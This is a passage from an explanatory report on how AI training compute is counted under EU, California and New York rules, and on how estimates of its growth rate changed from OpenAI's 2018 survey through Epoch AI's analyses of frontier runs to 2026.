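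A position paper in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, called for removing this requirement on the grounds that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute spent on the portions that end up in the final training mix. The Commission's rule avoids part of this problem because discarded samples also count, so developers do not have to trace which ones survived. But the guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discarded. A developer therefore has to decide whether a rejected batch was part of a successful effort and so counts.

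### Distilled models and older base models

In distillation, the small model benefits from the compute used to train the large one, but the European Commission excludes that compute from the small model's total. It does count the compute the large model uses to write private text for the small one. A developer could therefore use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a large model, keep it for internal use, and release a distilled version whose count is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

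New York first tried to close this gap with a clause in the original RAISE Act on models distilled from a frontier model, but the 2026 amendment removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the present wording in both states, the developer in this example would still count as a frontier developer because it had trained the large model. But the distilled model would probably not count as a frontier model, in which case the developer would not have to publish the transparency report that both laws require when a frontier model is released.

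Continued pretraining is easier to classify, because the new model contains the old model's parameters. Epoch includes the base model's compute, and the Commission includes the compute behind any parameters a developer reuses. Legal responsibility is harder to assign when a second company continues the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

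For example, suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would not normally become a provider in the EU, because the added compute is less than a third of the original, even though it is twice the EU threshold. In California and New York, the original and added compute count together, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would make the result a frontier model. It is less clear that the company would be a frontier developer, because that definition covers the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use".

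### Abandoned runs and shared base models

The European Commission excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", so it would not count an abandoned run whose parameters the developer discards. If the developer resumes training from the saved parameters, the earlier compute does count. In California and New York, an abandoned run can still matter, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations. All the rules leave out ordinary experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

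Developers often release several models that share one pretraining run. Epoch includes the base model's training compute in each model's total, so adding up these totals counts the same pretraining several times. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, both before and after release.

How post-training is counted can decide whether a developer passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer makes two versions, one for conversation and one for programming, with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training each. Each version has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. If the two versions count as one model and both branches are included, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over it. The guidelines do not say how to add up parallel branches.

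### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until GPT-5, each of OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT models took around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The comparison covers pretraining and post-training in the final run, and leaves out experiments.

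Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found better ways to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

If pretraining uses 100 times as much compute as post-training, tripling pretraining raises the total from 101 units to 301, while tripling post-training raises it only to 103. A developer with limited chips would therefore put more of them into post-training first.

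Epoch also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch cautions that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are illustrative, since Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than $500 million.

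This explains how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch says this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow because the model has to generate every attempt, and developers need many experiments and good practice problems before they can scale it up. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

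A shortage of chips supports the same conclusion. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and training GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP, in line with the old trend, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch also considers whether OpenAI wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to run, but doubts that this explains much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

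OpenAI has not published compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the conclusion that GPT-5 took less is an inference. The evidence is better for GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, at 30 to 50 percent utilisation, give 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first estimate falls within this range, but the range is too wide to be a strong check.

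The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI points out that a developer could use a larger model to write synthetic data for a smaller one, and asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's training. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 this way and the count included GPT-4.5's training, GPT-5's total would be larger than GPT-4.5's by definition. Under the Commission's rules, only the compute used to generate the data would be added, so GPT-5's total could still be lower.

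Epoch expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, and it probably did. The estimate of around 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about five times the estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5.

### The share of reinforcement learning

When post-training used 1 percent of the compute, including it in a count made little difference. All the stages after pretraining used 4.4 percent of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning was only part of that.

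Post-training's share of compute then rose quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at one-hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Epoch's staff wrote in September 2025 that this growth could not continue for much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the total budget. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining.

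These sources describe a trend and do not measure the share in any particular model. The evidence is weaker for 2026 models. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra probably covers only pretraining, and OpenAI has not said how much compute the reinforcement learning used. If it used as much as pretraining, Astra's total would be twice the estimate.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. During reinforcement learning the model generates text, and the chip has to reload the parameters from memory for every token, so it often performs fewer operations per second than in pretraining. If reinforcement learning took as many chip-hours as pretraining but the chips performed half as many operations per second, it would account for half the chip-hours and only a third of the FLOP. A statement that a developer used "half its training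 compute" on reinforcement learning could refer to either unit.

Whether to count reinforcement learning matters more when it uses a large share of training compute. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold in California and New York. Counting only pretraining would put it well below. Leaving out reinforcement learning would also show growth in training compute slowing in 2025, even if developers had only moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

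### Number formats

Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but a chip can multiply them with simpler circuits and move them from memory faster. This is why an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI and the European Commission still count an operation in either format as one FLOP, and the state laws do not distinguish between formats.

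Counting operations equally at every numerical precision makes sense if the purpose is to predict what a model can do. The number of operations depends on the model's size and the amount of training text, regardless of the number format. An 8-bit run and a 16-bit run with the same count should produce similar models, as long as the lower precision does not harm learning.

FLOP is an imperfect guide to cost because chips run faster with smaller number formats. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers and 35 million with 8-bit numbers. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $175 million or $88 million. According to Cooley, the original RAISE Act covered a model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. Whether the law covered a model could therefore depend on its number format.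 The 2026 amendment removed the cost test.

The saving from 8-bit training may be smaller in practice. DeepSeek-V3's training run reached only 17 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak. At that utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 83 million chip-hours, more than the 16-bit run in the example.

Number formats also affect comparisons between years. Developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019, then moved to 16 bits and, in some cases, later to 8. Epoch labels the format of each entry in its database with a language model, which had an error rate of 4 percent in a test on 192 models. The H100 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones, partly because it has special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Some of the growth in FLOP since 2018 therefore came from switching to lower-precision operations, and spending on training grew more slowly than the FLOP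 count.

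## How the growth rate was measured, 2018 to 2024

The measured growth rate of training compute depends on the estimate for each model, which models a survey includes, and what line the researchers fit to them. Surveys from 2018, 2022 and 2024 chose different models and fitted different lines, and their headline figures fell from more than 11 times a year to between 4 and 5 times. Part of that fall reflects a real slowdown around 2018, and the rest comes from those choices.

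All three surveys fitted lines in the same basic way. The researchers plotted the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and found the straight line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

### OpenAI's 15 systems

The first widely quoted growth rate came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They plotted 15 systems that were well known, "used a lot of compute for their time", and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The systems ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017.

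Compute on the fitted line doubled every 3.4 months. That is growth by a factor of 11.5 a year, which the post rounds to 10. The post's first version gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, so both figures appear in later work. AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

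Errors in the individual estimates hardly affect this result. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, which is small compared with a rise of more than five orders of magnitude.

The selection rule matters far more, because it admits only systems that were large for their time. OpenAI left some influential results that used modest compute out of the fit and listed them separately. One was the original transformer, published in 2017, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published four months later, used nearly 20,000 times as much. The line therefore describes the projects that used the most compute each year, and compute for the typical important paper could follow a quite different trend.

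In 2019, OpenAI added ten older results, going back to 1959. The compute used for these results doubled about every two years until 2012, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year.

The post attributed the faster growth after 2012 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term.

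### Early doubts about extrapolation

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. According to the summary in the essay *On AI and Compute*, he argued that firms were driving the trend by spending more, because compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used by the largest projects. If compute doubled every 3.5 months and compute per dollar every 14 to 42 months, spending on the largest run must have grown six- to ninefold a year.

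Another objection, made in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, was that the data covered only the best-resourced projects. The data would matter a great deal if progress depends on what the least constrained team can do, and much less if it depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov added recent large runs to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute of the largest run grew about tenfold a year between 2015 and 2018, but less than 1.3-fold a year between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

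There were so few large runs that a single estimate could change the measured trend. An earlier calculation on the forum LessWrong estimated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing StarCraft, took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have roughly continued the trend. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov used the figures from DeepMind's later paper, 12 agents and 44 days, and got 2 × 10²³. A commenter then noticed a confusion between single chips and boards of several chips, and correcting it reduced the figure to 6 × 10²², one-fortieth of the first estimate.

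Lohn and Musser (2022), in the CSET report *AI and Compute*, calculated how long the 3.4-month doubling trend could remain affordable. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, while the trend predicted 20,000 on the day of its release. By the end of 2021, the trend predicted just over a million, which would have cost more than $450 million at Google's cloud prices. If the trend had continued, the largest model would have cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser also estimated the supply of chips, and found that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already.

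They were right that the trend would break. If it had continued, it would have reached about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by June 2026, roughly 10,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

They were less successful in predicting what would replace it. They expected progress to come far more from better algorithms and hardware than from large increases in compute, but developers kept spending heavily on larger runs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with the price of the chips spread over their working life. If the price of compute had stayed constant, doubling compute every 3.4 months would have required costs to grow by a factor of 11.5 a year.

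### 123 systems and three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI's original 15. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onward were too recent to have collected many citations, so the researchers chose those by judgement.

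They then removed five systems whose compute, on a logarithmic scale, was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems from about the same time. Most of these were from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They set no matching upper limit because they were interested in the largest models. To calculate uncertainty ranges, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamplings of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

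| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× | 1.3–1.6× |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× |
| Large-scale systems, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 1.6–3.0× |

The paper also gives the first doubling time as 20 months and, in its conclusion, as 18 months. The growth rate is between 1.5 and 1.6 times a year in every case. Starting the deep-learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time by only about a tenth of a month.

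Growth since 2009 also differed by field. Compute grew by a factor of 5.7 a year for 36 language systems and 4 a year for 25 vision systems. The 13 game-playing systems followed no consistent trend, and the uncertainty range for their growth included a decline.

The researchers recognised that their sample was uneven. Obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from decades ago, so a larger dataset would probably gain more small recent experiments than small old ones. This would make growth before 2010 look slightly slower.

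### Why 3.4 months became 6

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted lines to their own data for the period OpenAI had covered, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. The table shows how the estimated growth rate changes with the sample and the period.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
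| All in the larger dataset | 2012–2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Without the large-scale systems | 2012–2017 | 24 | 4.5 months | 6.3× |
| All in the larger dataset | 2012–2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Without the large-scale systems | 2012–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

OpenAI's selection of systems was small and favoured expensive projects, but compute grew almost as fast in a broader set with twice as many systems from the same years. That result was uncertain, because the 95 percent range for the doubling time was 2.8 to 6.2 months, which included the later figure.

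Removing the seven large-scale systems, which included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, lengthened the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months. These systems had a strong effect because they came near the end of the period. For example, if 15 systems were spread evenly over five years and lay exactly on a line rising tenfold a year, giving the last system 100 times as much compute would raise the fitted rate to almost 14-fold a year. Giving the middle system 100 times as much would raise the whole line without changing its slope. By 2022, the AlphaGo programs were in the middle of the data, and removing the large-scale systems no longer changed the rate.

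The longer period made the biggest difference, but growth after 2017 was faster than the 5.7-month doubling time suggests. For systems from December 2017 to February 2022 alone, compute doubled every 4.5 months, which is growth of 6.3 times a year. Growth was faster in each part of the period than in the whole because the line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that. A single line through all the points has to cover that drop, so it rises more slowly than the line for either part.

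Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for why their result differed from OpenAI's. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large systems may have appeared in late 2015, which OpenAI had mixed with the rest. They preferred the second explanation because it fitted the years after 2017 better, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Even with the very large systems removed, the trend line for the earlier years ends about five times higher than the starting point of the line for the later years. The later sample probably contained a larger share of modest projects.

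Many forecasts had relied on OpenAI's earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, concluded that these forecasts had been biased toward rapid developments by about a factor of two.

### Was there a large-scale era?

In late 2015, a few systems began to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend implied, which is the argument for treating them as a separate group. They included AlphaGo, the first DeepMind program to beat a professional Go player. Compute for the remaining systems kept growing at nearly the same rate, 4.8 times a year before 2016 and 4.1 times afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the jump to large companies becoming willing to spend much more on a few flagship projects. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for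 GPT-3.

The researchers first picked out the systems in the group by eye on the chart. They then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice, and settled on including systems whose logarithm of compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years.

When Jsevillamol (Sevilla's username), Villalobos and colleagues (2022) announced the paper on LessWrong, a commenter called StellaAthena criticized this procedure. She thought the researchers had just given a new label to each year's most expensive models. She asked why the group left out large language models such as Turing NLG, GPT-J and Switch, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to very different conclusions.

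Sevilla replied that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience" and listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the line. He still defended the distinction, because a single trend explained the sudden jumps around 2016 less well. The researchers later added to the paper a test with lower thresholds, which enlarged the group from 20 systems to 26 and then 32. The group's growth rate fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 times a year.

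The test shows that the growth rate depends little on the threshold, but it does not show that the large-scale group is distinct. This kind of rule finds such a group in almost any data. If the logarithms of compute followed a bell curve, about 22 percent of systems would be more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. The paper's rule selected 20 of the 83 systems since 2016, or 24 percent. The evidence for a separate era is therefore the jump in late 2015, which only a few systems made.

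The gap between the two groups also narrowed. According to the fitted lines, the large-scale systems used about 1,300 times as much compute as the others at the start of 2016 and about 30 times as much by early 2022. The researchers suggested reasons why the largest systems might have grown more slowly, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. They also noted that the slowdown might be noise.

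Systems that set a new compute record showed almost no slowdown. Without the two largest AlphaGo programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the record grew by a factor of 3.2 per year from 2009 to 2016 and 3.0 per year from 2016 to 2022. The researchers write in their conclusion that they "are not confident in the distinction" between large-scale and regular-scale models.

### Epoch's 2024 update

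Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 estimates for models since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier paper. It replaced the large-scale category with a simpler one, frontier models, which are those among the ten largest by training compute when released. Unlike the old rule, this one does not depend on the average of the other models in the dataset, so adding many small models does not change which ones qualify. The choice of ten has little effect, since any cutoff from 5 to 20 gives growth of 5.2 to 5.4 times a year.

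| Models | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 5.2 months |
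| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× | 5.2 months |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× | 4.2 months |

Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The clearest exception, the 9.5-fold rate for notable language models, includes a period when they were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Language models used little compute by comparison in 2017 and reached the frontier around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, the compute used by the largest ones grew about as fast as at the frontier as a whole. A line fitted to OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone gives 10.9 times a year, but it is based on only five models and the range is 4 to 63.

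The analysis supported the idea of a large-scale era only as a slowdown in the growth of frontier models' compute. In all of the resampled datasets, a line with a bend fitted the frontier models better than a straight line, and the best fit put the bend at the start of 2018. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had found a similar slowdown in Epoch AI's data, using only models with at least 10 percent of the previous record-holder's compute. Epoch suggested that researchers could scale up early deep-learning experiments quickly because these were small relative to the hardware available, but that growth became harder beyond about 10²² FLOP, where they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch was not confident in this explanation.

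Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, which made them unusual examples of machine learning. Including them would lower the estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because their high compute near the start of the period makes the trend flatter.

As a test, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3 (May 2020), which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, growth of 4 times a year would give about 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times a year would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is between these, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The trend of doubling every 3.4 months would have given nearly 3 × 10²⁶, over ten times that estimate.

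This test is weaker than it looks because the data used to estimate the 4-to-5-fold rate included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Those rates would give projections for March 2023 of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls within that range too, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had a high projection about nine times the low one.

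## The largest training runs since 2020

In its latest update, in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. That figure is based on the five largest models. In 2024, Epoch AI found the same growth rate for the ten largest, with a range of 3.1 to 7.3 times a year.

Epoch's sample includes each language model that was among the five largest by training compute when it came out, even if larger models have since overtaken it. Epoch fits the trend line only to these models, so most releases don't affect it, however many people use them, and the line usually runs somewhat below the record for training compute.

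Epoch can rank only models that have a compute estimate, and in Costa's sample no closed model released in 2026 had one. A smaller open model may therefore take a closed model's place in the top five, which would lower the recent end of the trend line.

Epoch also reports that compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5 times a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, while growth from January 2020 to November 2026 would be about 60,000 times. The trend line therefore probably covers only part of the period. If it starts with GPT-3 in May 2020, for example, the 5.7 years end in early 2026, and models released since then have had little or no effect on the rate.

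### The highest estimates

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table lists it with other models that held or approached the record.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Confident: OpenAI published the figure |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Speculative: rests on a leak |
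| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | Outside estimate; xAI gave no total |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate; range 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate; xAI gave no total |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 10²⁷ | Outside estimate; range 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Only the GPT-3 figure comes from the developer. The middle of GPT-6 Astra's range is about twice the estimate for Grok 4, but the lower end is below it, so Grok 4 could still be the larger run.

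OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra without publishing its training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both likely to be continuing the pretraining of existing models (reply to backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra that way, its total includes all the compute used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, and it would be the newest entry at the top of the table.

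### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI attributes the growth to developers using more chips at once, training for longer, and using faster chips. It found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 1.5, among 38 top-five language models released since 2020 whose training duration is known or estimated. Dividing the overall growth factor of 5 a year by 1.4 leaves a factor of 3.6 a year for the number and speed of chips together, including any change in utilisation.

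Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Training time accounts for log 1.4 / log 5, or about a fifth. Epoch gives about a third for the period since 2018, but a fifth is the better figure for the years since 2020. In the 2024 analysis, frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018, and training time would have had to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year to account for a third of that growth.

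Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra shows how much of the rest came from using more chips and how much from using faster ones. The table uses the leaked details for GPT-4 and the middle of the assumed ranges for Astra's duration and utilisation.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Increase | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0× | 1.5× |
| 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 2,500 | 8.0× | 1.8× |
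| Days of training | 95 | 105 (assumed) | 1.1× | 1.03× |
| Utilisation | 33% | 40% (assumed) | 1.2× | 1.06× |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 43× | 3.0× |

Between these two models, faster chips contributed more than half of the growth and additional chips a little over a third. Two models are too few to establish a general split. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Astra's chips are two generations newer, so chip speed probably accounts for more of the growth here than it would between typical runs. OpenAI's figure of 100,000 chips is also a minimum, so additional chips may have contributed more. However, if OpenAI trained Astra with 8-bit numbers, each chip was up to 16 times as fast, which could raise the share from faster chips.

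Faster chips also cost more, so compute per dollar has grown more slowly than compute per chip. Epoch's study of training time uses a growth rate of 1.35 times a year, while Epoch's newer figure is 1.49 times a year since 2023. Compute per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that OpenAI used for Astra, grew to more than half of new spending.

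Epoch estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Since training compute grows by a factor of 5, the cost per unit of compute falls by a factor of 1.43 a year, which is between the two measured rates. On a logarithmic scale again, larger budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

### Why runs may stop getting longer

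A developer that trains for longer gets more compute from the same chips, but it also commits itself to the chips and methods it had at the start. Suppose it wants to finish on a fixed date and can choose when to begin. If it waits, it has less time, but each dollar buys more computation and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Let G be the factor by which these two improvements together raise efficiency in a year, and L the length of the run in years. The useful training that the developer gets for its money is then proportional to

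L × G^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, so G = 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's own analysis has the same median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and Epoch rounds this to a limit of about nine months.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts at 2 to 6 times a year. With hardware progress held at 1.35 times a year, the formula gives a best run length of 12 months at the low end of that range and under 6 months at the high end. A developer whose methods improve quickly has more to lose by committing to a long run.

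By the same formula, a run half as long as the best length yields 82 percent as much useful training, and a run twice as long yields 74 percent. Developers gain little by going from four months to nine, and a competitor's release could easily matter more than that gain. The argument gives a good reason why runs should not last for years, but it is weaker as a prediction that they will reach nine months.

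If the measured trend continues, Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, a typical frontier run in September 2026 would last close to seven months. The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Astra are all shorter, between 90 and 165 days. If Astra took about 105 days and run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from there, they would not reach the limit until 2029.

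Epoch leaves growing budgets out of its main scenario. A developer that expects to own more chips next year has another reason to wait. If training budgets grow by 3.5 times a year, including that growth in G would cut the best run length to about 4.5 months. Epoch thinks this effect is limited in practice, because with some engineering effort a developer can add new chips to a run that has already started.

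In continued pretraining, a developer releases an early version of a model and keeps training the same parameters, so it has a product before the run ends. Nesov guesses that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable, its strongest public model, and that version 5.2 is version 5.0 with more training. The total training time behind a model could therefore pass nine months even if no developer plans a nine-month run.

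If training time stopped growing and nothing made up for it, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Epoch points out that developers could compensate by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites.

Data centers large enough for the next few increases in training compute already exist or are under construction. Colossus 2, the data center in Memphis with about 1.5 million H100e, has roughly six times the capacity of the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI reported for Astra. If its owner used the site for nothing but one 105-day run at 40 percent of peak 16-bit performance, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or one year of trend growth beyond Astra. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch expects to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the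 same conditions. Developers that want more must plan well ahead, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

### OpenAI's models alone

The growth rate depends much more on the choice of endpoints than on the choice between five and ten models. OpenAI's GPT series is a good example because each main version was among the largest language models of its time. The table lists GPT-1, from June 2018, at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and Astra at 10²⁷ FLOP.

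| From | To | Years | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | GPT-4 | 4.8 | 1.2 million× | 19× |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 2.8 | 68× | 4.5× |
| GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 3,200× | 3.6× |
| GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | 3.5 | 48× | 3.0× |
| GPT-1 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.2 | 56 million× | 8.7× |

The growth rate of training compute depends on the starting model. It is 19 times a year from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but 3.0 times a year from GPT-4 onward. The first figure is high because OpenAI spent so little on GPT-1. Between 2018 and 2020, it could multiply its training compute thousands of times within the limits of existing hardware and a modest budget.

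Across the whole range of estimates for Astra, training compute has grown between 2.3 and 4.4 times a year since GPT-4. To keep up with growth of 5 times a year, Astra would have needed about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above the top of its range. An error in the GPT-4 figure could close the gap only if GPT-4's true compute were much lower and Astra's were near its maximum.

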